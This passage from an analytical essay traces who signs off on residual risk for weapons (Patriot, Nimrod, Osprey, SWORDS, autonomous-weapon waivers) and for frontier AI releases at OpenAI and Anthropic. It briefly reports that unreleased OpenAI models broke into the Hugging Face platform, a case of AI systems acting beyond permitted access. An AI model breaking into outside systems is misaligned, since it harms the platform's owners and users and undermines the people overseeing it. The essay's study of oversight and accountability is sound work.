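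The U.S. Army once had a stricter agreement for a similar purpose, set out in its *Policy for Interim Materiel Release (IMR) to Approved Units* (2002), which covered early equipment for the new Stryker brigades and some other units. The developer and a general officer of the receiving command both signed the agreement, which included a plan for the unfinished work, with timelines for the test command's evaluation and the safety risk assessment. This was better than a list of known hazards because the general could see what nobody had yet checked and when the results were due. The agreement lasted at most a year, with up to two one-year extensions. An urgent release normally lasts as long as the operation does, although the Army must review the safety assessment at least once a year.

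Testing continues while the troops use the weapon. The test command and other specialists recommend further tests to the program executive officer, and testers carry them out as far as the supply of equipment allows. The weapon can receive a full release only if the Army has a lasting use for it and the program manager finishes development and meets all the ordinary requirements. If the Army keeps the weapon only for emergencies, it updates the urgent release instead, so a weapon can remain in the inventory for years without ever passing the ordinary checks.

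### The SWORDS robots in Iraq

SWORDS was a small tracked robot with a machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired by remote control. In early 2005 the Army planned to send 18 of them to Iraq within months. Three arrived in 2007, with the 3rd Infantry Division.

In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the executive in charge of the Army's ground combat programs, told a robotics conference that the gun had moved when it was not supposed to. *Popular Mechanics* cited the remark to explain a withdrawal of the robots from Iraq, then published a correction. The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, said that the robots were still there and that there had been three unintended movements, all during tests before the robot's safety certification in 2006, from causes that included a loose wire and a broken solder joint. If that account is right, the long delay was useful because testers found faults in an armed machine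 before soldiers had to work beside it.

By 2004, the U.S. Army's regulation already had a section on urgent releases. If the Army followed that procedure for SWORDS, there should be a validated request, a safety assessment, an acceptance by the receiving command and a release approval. The best-known press accounts identify the division and report the safety certification, but they don't name the general who accepted the risk or the person who signed the certification. Fahey is the most senior official they quote, but his public comments about the robots don't show that he accepted their risk.

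The documents may still exist. In the National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority*, the Army proposed to keep materiel release files, including those for urgent releases, at least until a full release was complete. SWORDS appears never to have received a full release, so read literally, the proposal would not yet allow the Army to destroy its file. An Army investigator with access to the file might therefore be able to trace who was responsible, even though that information is missing from the public accounts.

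### One executive for delivery and release

In July 2026 the Army gave the power to release equipment to its portfolio acquisition executives. *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Army had created these six posts only that January.

Previously, the power to approve releases lay largely outside the programs. The commander of one of the Army Materiel Command's main subordinate commands approved the interim releases of 2002. In 2010 those commands still ran most of the offices that checked each file and sent a recommendation to the release authority. In at least one exception, the joint program executive office for chemical and biological defense already approved the release of the equipment it developed, so the new policy extends an existing arrangement to the whole Army.

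McCallum argues that whoever is accountable for the result should have the authority. A portfolio executive is responsible for schedule, safety and maintenance together, and can weigh them in one decision. Under the old process, equipment could wait for months in administrative review without senior leaders knowing. The argument is serious because an official who gets blamed for accidents but not for delays will tend to ask for one more document, which leaves troops in combat waiting for equipment they need.

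The objection is that under the new policy, the executives whom the Army evaluates on delivery also decide whether a weapon is safe enough to deliver. A logistics commander had less to gain from releasing a weapon on time and could refuse without damaging a program of their own. An executive who refuses delays their own portfolio.

The new method of choosing requirements adds to this concern. Programs used to start with a long list of requirements and ask permission to remove items. In the pilot, they first assessed their own tolerance for risk, based on urgency, complexity, scale and how long the equipment would last. They then chose the requirements they considered relevant from a library, and agreed at the start with safety, test and maintenance specialists on the evidence they would need. Early agreement can prevent pointless work, but McCallum presents it as a replacement for disputes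 at the end of the process, and some of those disputes presumably began because a late test revealed a danger.

The evidence from the pilot is inconclusive. According to a photo caption in McCallum's article, 14 of the 26 programs participated, so the other 12 may have been the control group. The programs reported less paperwork and faster decisions. The program that saved more than eight months was Launched Effects, whose drones reached soldiers in California and Alaska in April and May 2026. That saving is longer than the six-month pilot, so it is presumably measured against the delivery date planned under the old process. Launched Effects is also only one program, and the Army may have chosen to highlight it because it did well.

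Even if McCallum had reported accident rates, six months would have been too short to measure rare accidents. There is no comparable evidence that the change has harmed anyone. It would help to know how many releases portfolio executives refuse or restrict, and the accident rates of the equipment they approve. For now, the policy has made it easier to identify who released a weapon, but less clear whether anyone independent of the program could have stopped the release.

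### Waivers for autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 requires a senior review of such weapons in addition to the ordinary approvals. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers consider, among other things, whether the weapon has been adequately tested under realistic conditions. Some weapons are exempt from the review, such as supervised systems that defend a crewed vehicle by shooting down incoming rockets.

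The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive all of this review except the legal part in cases of urgent military need, at the request of the senior officials involved. This makes responsibility for a waiver easy to trace but highly concentrated. The Deputy Secretary chairs the group that oversees the department's response to urgent needs, according to the Department of Defense, and is one of only two people who can declare the kind of combat emergency that allows officials to waive testing laws. The same person could therefore press for an autonomous weapon, declare the emergency and waive the review.

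In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that moved some of this power to a committee, the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding, and it states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment (the match between what an AI system does and what people intend). The board's power could in principle extend to Directive 3000.09, which is department policy, not statute. A board's decision is harder to attribute than the Deputy Secretary's, unless the minutes record who proposed each waiver and who agreed to it.

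The board cannot set aside testing requirements that Congress has written into law, but other officials sometimes can. Since December 2023, a note in the U.S. Code has allowed the head of a military department, with the Secretary of Defense's approval, to use the urgent procedures to exploit a new technology for up to a year. The department may spend up to $100 million a year in this way. The note does not mention AI, but a new AI system could easily qualify. Congress prohibited waivers of the chapter that contains the rules on competition between suppliers, but did not similarly protect testing requirements.

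Waiving tests is riskier for an AI weapon than for the drone's motor. Engineers who skip the motor tests can still study the design and the records of similar motors. They can learn little by inspecting a trained neural network, so waiving its tests removes most of the evidence the official signing for the weapon would have had.

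## Tracing the signature after weapons accidents

After an accident, investigators can check whether the records lead to a person who accepted the risk. US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. A British Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, had four fatal crashes between March 2022 and November 2023. All three systems had shown warning signs for years, but the records lead to named people only for the Nimrod.

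### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot combines a radar, missile launchers and a computer that classifies every object the radar tracks. If the computer classifies one as an incoming missile, the crew has very little time to decide whether to override that classification. During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army used Patriot to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles. The batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

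Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator. Two days later, a Patriot radar was tracking a US F-16 when the F-16's pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and hit it with a missile. No one was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot crews mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

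The military had known for years that this could happen. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* quotes a 1996 Pentagon report on "very high 'fratricide' levels" in early 1990s tests, meaning Patriot often tried to shoot down friendly planes. The military also confirmed problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, a Patriot would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s had its simulated missiles been real. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites a military spokesperson who said Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 field evaluation. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's operational tests from 1994 to 2001, told CBS he believed the people running Patriot knew about the problem but gave priority to hitting enemy missiles.

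Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, examined for the Army Research Laboratory what had happened to these warnings. Operational tests had shown that the computer misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct this in later software, and the information did not reach the crews' training or procedures. The program assumed that operators would make up for the computer's errors, but nobody tested whether they could. When crews made mistakes in tests, officials usually called them training problems for someone else to fix later, and most were never fixed. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

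After the war, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance. Its public summary (Defense Science Board, 2005) called the missile defence a substantial success because the batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. But the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve" for a lasting fix. The batteries also received too little information from other radars and headquarters. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

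That ratio matters because even a very reliable computer will make mistakes if it tracks enough friendly aircraft. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed them millions of times. Suppose the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million observations. Three million observations would then produce three false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so a crew that fired at a missile on its screen would have a one in four chance of firing at its own side. The hazard looks negligible when it is measured per observation rather than per warning. The standard's risk table has the same problem with units of exposure.

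The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado matched them. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence, and their training taught them to fire early and trust the system. They had about a minute to decide according to the inquiry, and less than ten seconds according to Hawley. Either way, they had little chance of discovering that the computer was wrong.

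None of these accounts identifies an official who had accepted the risk in writing. The Defense Science Board lists about forty briefings it received and, judging by their titles, none dealt with who had accepted the risk. The safety standard of the time already required someone to accept residual risk, so a signed form may exist. The board's full report is secret, as are the Army inquiry reports that Hawley used. But if an official had knowingly accepted that Patriot would sometimes fire on friendly aircraft, the board would probably have been less puzzled about why nobody had fixed the problem. It seems more likely that the evidence stayed in test reports and nobody wrote it up as a risk for someone to sign off on.

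No one in the program's management publicly answered for the deaths either. US Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The F/A-18 inquiry found that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but its public summary gave no details, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Ricks's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that Central Command took more than 20 months to release these findings and decided against disciplinary action. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible. Not disciplining them seems fair, since the program had given them a computer with known faults and taught them to trust it.

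*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) argues that accident studies concentrate too much on the unit that operated a weapon and too little on the contractors and procurement officials who shaped it. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard in 1988, for example, the 153-page official report referred to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never to RCA, the company that developed the ship's combat system. The paper traces the Patriot shootdowns to a process, going back at least to a 1985 software contract, in which users could comment only when it was too late to change the basic design. This explanation is convincing, but it spreads responsibility over so many people and years that no particular person is accountable. If someone had signed to accept the known faults at each software upgrade, investigators would have had a person to question.

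In 2006 Hawley's team helped test new software meant to correct the faults, and simulated friendly-fire incidents were still too frequent. The program's request for a conditional materiel release, which lets the Army issue equipment before it meets every requirement, mostly left out the problems with the crews' performance and training. An official who relied on that request would have accepted the risk without learning what the test had shown.

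### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter Royal Air Force service, in 1969. On 2 September 2006, XV230 had just refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan when the crew received a fire warning. Fuel had leaked onto a hot air duct in a bay that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the warning, killing all 14 people aboard.

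The Nimrod was given air-to-air refuelling because of the Falklands War. The first aircraft equipped for it arrived in early May 1982, about a month after the war began, according to an RAF history hosted by the Old Cranwellians. Another passage in the same collection describes a Nimrod installation, apparently the refuelling equipment, that experts had previously called unfeasible. This history alone does not establish that a rushed wartime modification killed the crew 24 years later.

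Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led a two-year inquiry for the Defence Secretary and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, attributes the loss to three design flaws: the original hot air duct of about 1969, an addition to it in about 1979, and the permanent refuelling installation of about 1989. The engineers who designed the permanent version were no longer working to a wartime deadline. Wartime urgency explains why the Nimrod acquired the equipment, but not why the hazard remained through another 17 years of peacetime engineering and review. Haddon-Cave considered an overflow during refuelling the most likely source of the fuel, and a leak from a pipe coupling the next most likely.

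The best chance to find the hazard came with the Nimrod's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulations of September 2002 required one for every military aircraft. The work took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer's successor, did most of the analysis, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team completed it, and the technology company QinetiQ served as independent adviser. The review makes it possible to follow the fatal fire hazard, number H73, through their hands:

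1. BAE Systems listed H73 but left it "Open" and "Unclassified", which meant that nobody had properly assessed it. The company left 40 per cent of all the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified.
2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work. Haddon-Cave concluded that it deliberately concealed how many hazards remained open.
3. QinetiQ signed off on the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.
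4. The project team, which had not read the reports carefully, also signed off.
5. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

Unlike the Patriot program, the Nimrod team had written down the fatal hazard, classified it and put it through formal approval. The approval was worth little because the people responsible had not examined the evidence. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that they signed off on the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Staff at the Nimrods' home base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed, so the people exposed to the risk could not point out that fuel leaks were common.

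Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But by the same statistics that apply to a clean series of tests, 30 years without such a fire are compatible with a rate of one fire every ten years. The safety record also became a poorer guide as the aircraft aged and the RAF used them heavily over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. In November 2004 a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

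The review criticised ten people: three at BAE Systems, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ, and two successive heads of the Defence Logistics Organisation. The two logistics chiefs had overseen budget cuts and reorganisations meant to reduce costs by 20 per cent in five years. A 1998 report had already warned that shrinking resources and growing demands could threaten the fleet's safety. By criticising these two, Haddon-Cave traced responsibility well beyond the people who handled the paperwork, which the public reports on Patriot did not do.

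According to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave judged people by what was reasonable to expect of them at the time, given their rank and role, and named them only where he considered it fair and in the public interest. This standard matters because fear of blame can stop people from reporting problems. He argued for a "just culture", which holds people accountable for their conduct but does not punish honest reporting.

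The review had no statutory powers, so public criticism was the main consequence it could impose. According to a Ministry of Defence statement, the Defence Secretary apologised and admitted that the ministry had failed in its duty. In a statement posted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, one contractor accepted full responsibility for its failings.

A campaigner on military air safety has criticised Haddon-Cave too. On his website, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, the campaigner argues that the failures began well before 1998 and that Haddon-Cave ignored evidence of this. He says the project team's leader should have inherited an up-to-date safety case instead of having to commission one. If so, part of the blame belongs to officials whom the review never named. The campaigner is hardly neutral, since he sees the review as confirming his own earlier evidence, but the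 review's account of the design flaws also points to decisions made decades earlier.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", because the people writing them tended to start by assuming the equipment was safe. He recommended that the services write short, plain ones themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. In his 2017 speech he agreed with two safety specialists at the University of York that a case should argue "the risks are controlled" rather than "the system is safe". That wording also makes it easier to ask who is controlling each risk, and how.

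### Duty holders

The Ministry of Defence had many safety committees, but it was "difficult to divine who was responsible or accountable for what", as Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, put it. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records the government's plan for a new military aviation authority. The regulator began work in 2010 and introduced duty holders, named officers who are personally responsible for risk to life in the flying they oversee. There are three levels:

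| Duty holder | Usual post | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Commander of an air station or aircraft force | Manages the risks of daily flying |
| Operating | Senior commander over several forces | Decides on risks that the delivery duty holder cannot reduce or accept |
| Senior | Head of the service, such as the Chief of the Air Staff | Decides on the gravest risks and answers to the Defence Secretary |

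Each duty holder must make sure that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A risk is as low as reasonably practicable when reducing it further would take far more money, time or trouble than the reduction would be worth. A duty holder who cannot meet both conditions must restrict the flying, stop it, or refer the risk to the next level. Some risks are serious enough to need a higher duty holder's decision even if both conditions are met.

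If this system had existed when Nimrod crews began to report fuel leaks near hot ducts, the station commander could have banned air-to-air refuelling at once but could not have paid to redesign the fuel system. A request for a redesign would have gone to the operating duty holder and perhaps to the head of the RAF. If they had decided to keep refuelling without a redesign, investigators could have identified who was responsible for that decision.

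The British system places risk acceptance in the chain of command that runs the activity, while the American system relies on acquisition officials. A British duty holder has daily contact with the crews and can stop them flying, which an American program manager usually cannot do. But a duty holder knows less about the design and depends on the equipment team for accurate information. If that team misjudges a hazard as badly as it did H73, the duty holder may accept the risk in good faith.

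This dependence caused problems early on. In 2011/12 the Military Aviation Authority acknowledged that it still had to clarify how duty holders and the organisations that support them divide responsibilities. The regulator acts on behalf of the Defence Secretary, whose ministry operates the aircraft, so it is independent of the squadrons but not of the department. On the page *The Military Aviation Authority*, the campaigner complains that most of the regulator's staff came from the RAF and consultants, with few specialists from the other services or the civil service. This complaint seems reasonable, because civilian engineers are less likely than RAF officers to depend on someone they regulate for their next job.

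A commander's responsibility can also exceed their resources. An officer may have to answer for an ageing aircraft while someone else controls the repair budget. The officer can still stop the flying, but this is a drastic step when superiors want the mission done, especially in wartime. The standard of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" is also hard to apply. According to Haddon-Cave, the coroner at the Nimrod inquest called for the fleet to be grounded because he misunderstood it. If he could make that mistake after hearing weeks of evidence, a busy station commander could make it too.

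### The Osprey's open risks

The Marine Corps declared the Osprey ready for operations in 2007 after a long and troubled development. It was not an urgent purchase, so its record shows what happens to known risks over many years of ordinary service.

The four crashes killed 20 people: four in Norway, five in California, three in Australia and eight off Japan. Investigators mainly blamed flying errors for the crashes in Norway and Australia. In the June 2022 crash in California, clutches between the engines and the rotors slipped and then suddenly re-engaged, a fault the services had known about since 2010. In the November 2023 crash off Japan, a gear in one of the rotor gearboxes broke apart. The Air Force investigation also faulted the crew's decision to keep flying despite repeated warnings.

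Two official reviews published in December 2025 examined risks that the Osprey program had identified but not resolved. One came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the other from Naval Air Systems Command, which manages the Osprey for the services that fly it. A risk can remain unresolved after an official has accepted it, usually on the understanding that a repair or redesign will follow.

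The Navy's reviewers concluded that the Osprey's total risk had grown since it entered service and that the program had not made repairs promptly. Some risks that could destroy an aircraft had gone unresolved for more than ten years. More than half of the most serious accidents in the previous four years involved failures of parts the program had already identified as major problems. Because engineers rate hazards separately, each official may have accepted a risk that looked tolerable on its own, without anyone accepting the combined risk to a crew.

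The GAO found that the program had not fully identified, analysed or responded to the Osprey's safety risks, and that the services did not routinely share information about hazards and accidents. It recommended a clearer oversight structure that defines who must resolve known risks, and the Department of Defense agreed. Judging by this recommendation, program officials apparently had the authority to accept risks for years without anyone being clearly responsible for resolving them.

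According to the Navy's review, some of the Osprey's gearbox gears had since 2006 contained steel impurities that could start cracks, but the program did not formally assess and accept the risk until March 2024, a few months after the crash off Japan. For most of the Osprey's service life there was no signature to trace, and even a carefully kept list of accepted risks would have omitted this one.

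Where someone did sign, the signer has often moved on. Managers of major US programs usually stay for about four years, so a risk that has been open for ten has probably had three managers. The first may have made a sensible decision, such as flying with a doubtful part for three years while engineers designed a better one. If the new part is late or the money goes elsewhere, crews will be exposed for much longer than the signer agreed to. Later managers inherit the risk without having judged the evidence themselves, and the first no longer has any power over it. An investigator can still find the original name, but it would be unfair to hold that person responsible for all ten years.

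The program has taken steps to reduce these risks. In 2023 it ordered crews to replace the clutch assemblies after a set number of flying hours, and after the crash off Japan the Navy restricted most flights to within 30 minutes of a suitable airfield. But the program expects the permanent replacements for the clutches and gearboxes to take until the 2030s. Grounding the fleet until then would leave the Marine Corps without its main transport aircraft, so somebody has to accept the risk in the meantime. A current official could accept it openly and set a date by which to decide again.

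### How the signature gets lost

Nobody seems to have written down the risk from Patriot's misclassification fault, or from the Osprey's gears until 2024. Many people knew part of the problem, but none had to decide whether to accept it. NASA's rule that cancelling a promised test counts as accepting a risk could be extended to leaving a known fault in a new version. Whoever approved a Patriot upgrade without correcting the misclassification would then have had to sign to accept the risk.

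Even then, the people in danger might have had no say. Patriot's users were Army crews, but it killed British and US Navy aviators. A representative of those crews could have agreed to the risk without consulting any aviators. When a weapon can hit friendly forces, the other services and allies whose aircraft share the airspace should also have to agree to the risk.

**Someone signs on poor evidence.** The Nimrod's paperwork was worse than having no safeguard, because it reassured people about an aircraft that nobody had properly examined. After the accident, however, the reports, meetings and ratings let Haddon-Cave establish who had failed to read what, whereas the public accounts of Patriot leave even the relevant office unclear. A simple improvement would be to have each signer state which documents they had read, a statement QinetiQ's representatives could hardly have signed truthfully.

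**Organisations lose track of risks after someone signs for them.** The most useful change for the Osprey would be to make risk acceptances expire on a fixed date or when the signer leaves, whichever comes first. The successor would then have to renew the acceptance, pay for the repair or restrict flying. New managers could easily end up signing a stack of inherited forms as a formality in their first week. Limiting the rule to hazards that can kill would keep the stack small enough to read.

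These cases cannot show how common such failures are, because investigators looked for the signatures only after people had died. Other programs may have equally old risks on their lists and have avoided accidents only by luck. A service could find out by checking each year, for a random sample of its open risks, whether the person who accepted each one is still in the post.

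## Working out who decides on a model's release

For US weapons, the greater the remaining risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it. At the leading AI companies, who decides mostly doesn't depend on the level of risk. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision whatever the risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with one other executive, and the board has to approve only in one unusual case.

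The companies set out these rights in their safety frameworks. Twelve companies published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the frameworks on risk governance, among other things.

Somebody with a right to decide has to approve a model before the company releases it, whereas somebody with only a right to stop the release has to object or it goes ahead. The user representative for a US weapon has more than a right to stop, because they can block a serious or high risk by not agreeing to it. The difference matters most after an accident, when investigators can ask the person who decided for their reasons, but a person who could have stopped the release can reply that nobody mentioned the problem.

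### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and it has two capability thresholds in each area. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create a danger with no precedent, and needs safeguards during development as well. The decision then goes through five steps:

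1. Staff run automated tests and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group.
2. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper testing.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report, which includes an assessment of the residual risk.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
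5. "OpenAI Leadership" decides.

In Appendix B, OpenAI defines its leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and makes that person responsible for "Making all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". This wording is close to military usage and makes clear which office accepts the risk. But Appendix B does not require the chief executive to announce a designation or put it in writing, so an outsider may be unable to tell who accepted the risk of a particular model. The same problem can arise in an urgent weapons purchase.

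The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's own safety leaders from several departments, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and chooses whether to reappoint them. The leadership can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This rule makes sense because a panel that could delay a release by withholding its advice would have a veto that nobody had openly given it, and it would be harder to say who was responsible for the decision.

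But the group is weaker than a weapons safety board or NASA's technical authorities, because all its recommendations, including negative ones, go to the same executive, and its members depend on that executive for their seats. The main protection is disclosure. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, to let employees request a summary of its recommendation (with some limits for sensitive information), and to publish the company's own reasons for major releases. An employee could therefore find out that the leadership had overruled the group, though the public might not.

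The group probably has more influence earlier in the process. It decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, and it judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it finds that a model is below High, it can recommend no further action, and nobody has to write a Safeguards Report. The group cannot stop a release, but its judgment can make one far easier, much as a low hazard rating does for a weapon.

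### A framework awaiting its replacement

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Unreleased OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, still under the existing framework.

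In the 2025 text, OpenAI said that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. The text gave no detailed safeguards for that level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, complains that the company therefore improvised Astra's safeguards instead of taking them from an existing standard. If nobody has written the standard in advance, the executive who accepts the risk also has to decide how much protection is enough.

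OpenAI has published parts of the new system separately. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, gave early guidelines for the safety documents OpenAI wants before training continues, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes controls for research, internal use and release. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so Appendix B remains the written rule on who decides.

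According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team behind the framework in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remained. Either way, OpenAI should say who now prepares the reports that the Safety Advisory Group reads.

### Companies instead of people

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It states that a model whose residual risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use", and that OpenAI may then deploy it. The sentence does not identify the approver. OpenAI does promise to document why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that justification, which is useful and goes some way towards a conditional acceptance of the risk.

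The chapter on responsibility names two companies but no people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for European purposes, but OpenAI does not say whether they could keep a model out of Europe. The chapter refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for further detail.

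OpenAI is more specific about who may propose changes to the document than about who may approve a model. For changes, it lists the Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and five individual posts, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel. It must also present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish directors.

In OpenAI's defence, following the reference to Appendix B does lead to the chief executive. The company also said when announcing the new document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Not For Private Gain nevertheless calls the new document watered-down. It complains, among other things, that the Safety Advisory Group loses its stated responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards.

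OpenAI's leadership has the final say on changes to the Preparedness Framework, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The leadership could therefore change who accepts residual risk by rewriting Appendix B, without amending the legal document that relies on it. OpenAI could fix this weakness by naming the responsible office in both documents.

### The Safety and Security Committee

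The Preparedness Framework refers to a single OpenAI board, but since October 2025 there have been two. One is the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, and the other is the board of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also has a stated public purpose. The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and its duty is to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity.

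The committee's main powers come from agreements that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they allowed the restructuring. Not For Private Gain reports that the committee can require the company to reduce risks, including by halting a release. The 2025 framework had only let the committee review decisions and demand information, while the board could reverse a decision. The agreements also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

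It is unclear whether the committee has to approve a release or can only stop one. Not For Private Gain describes an approval right over company actions related to safety and security. If that right covers releases, the committee shares responsibility for every model released. If the committee can only halt releases, a model can go out without the committee taking any action. OpenAI has not published the contract's wording or explained which decisions count as related to safety and security. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in 2026 about delays "prior to final review", which suggests that the committee examines at least some models before release.

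Independence is a second problem. In September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements require at least one more such director within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026, but Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had not yet designated one. The company had meanwhile appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a business that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer.

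Shared directors have the advantage of knowing the company's plans, and under the agreements they serve the same mission on both boards when deciding safety questions. But a director who has supported a launch at a company meeting may find it hard to halt that launch for the Foundation. The company's commercial success also matters to them in the rest of their work, and they cannot forget it just because a rule limits what they may consider.

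The committee's members are part-time directors, so it also needs people who can examine the evidence. The agreements require the company to provide the resources and personnel the Foundation reasonably needs, but Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI may have assigned staff without announcing it. If it has not, the committee depends largely on the managers whose decisions it reviews to tell it about any reason to stop a release.

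### Anthropic's two decision-makers

At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework. They already shared it under version 2.2 of that framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Staff reported on a model's capabilities and, where necessary, on its safeguards. The two executives then determined whether the model met the policy's requirements and decided whether to deploy it. If so, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward".

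Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. Its policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4 as current, according to Anthropic. The changes that bear on the decision are these:

| Version | In force from | Who decides, approves or learns of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and inform the board and the trust before going ahead |
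| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | The same two decide, and inform the board and the trust promptly after approving a Risk Report; the board and the trust must approve the report in one special case |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies that it may pause even where the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings |
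| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | No significant change to decision rights |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, receive the full Risk Report |

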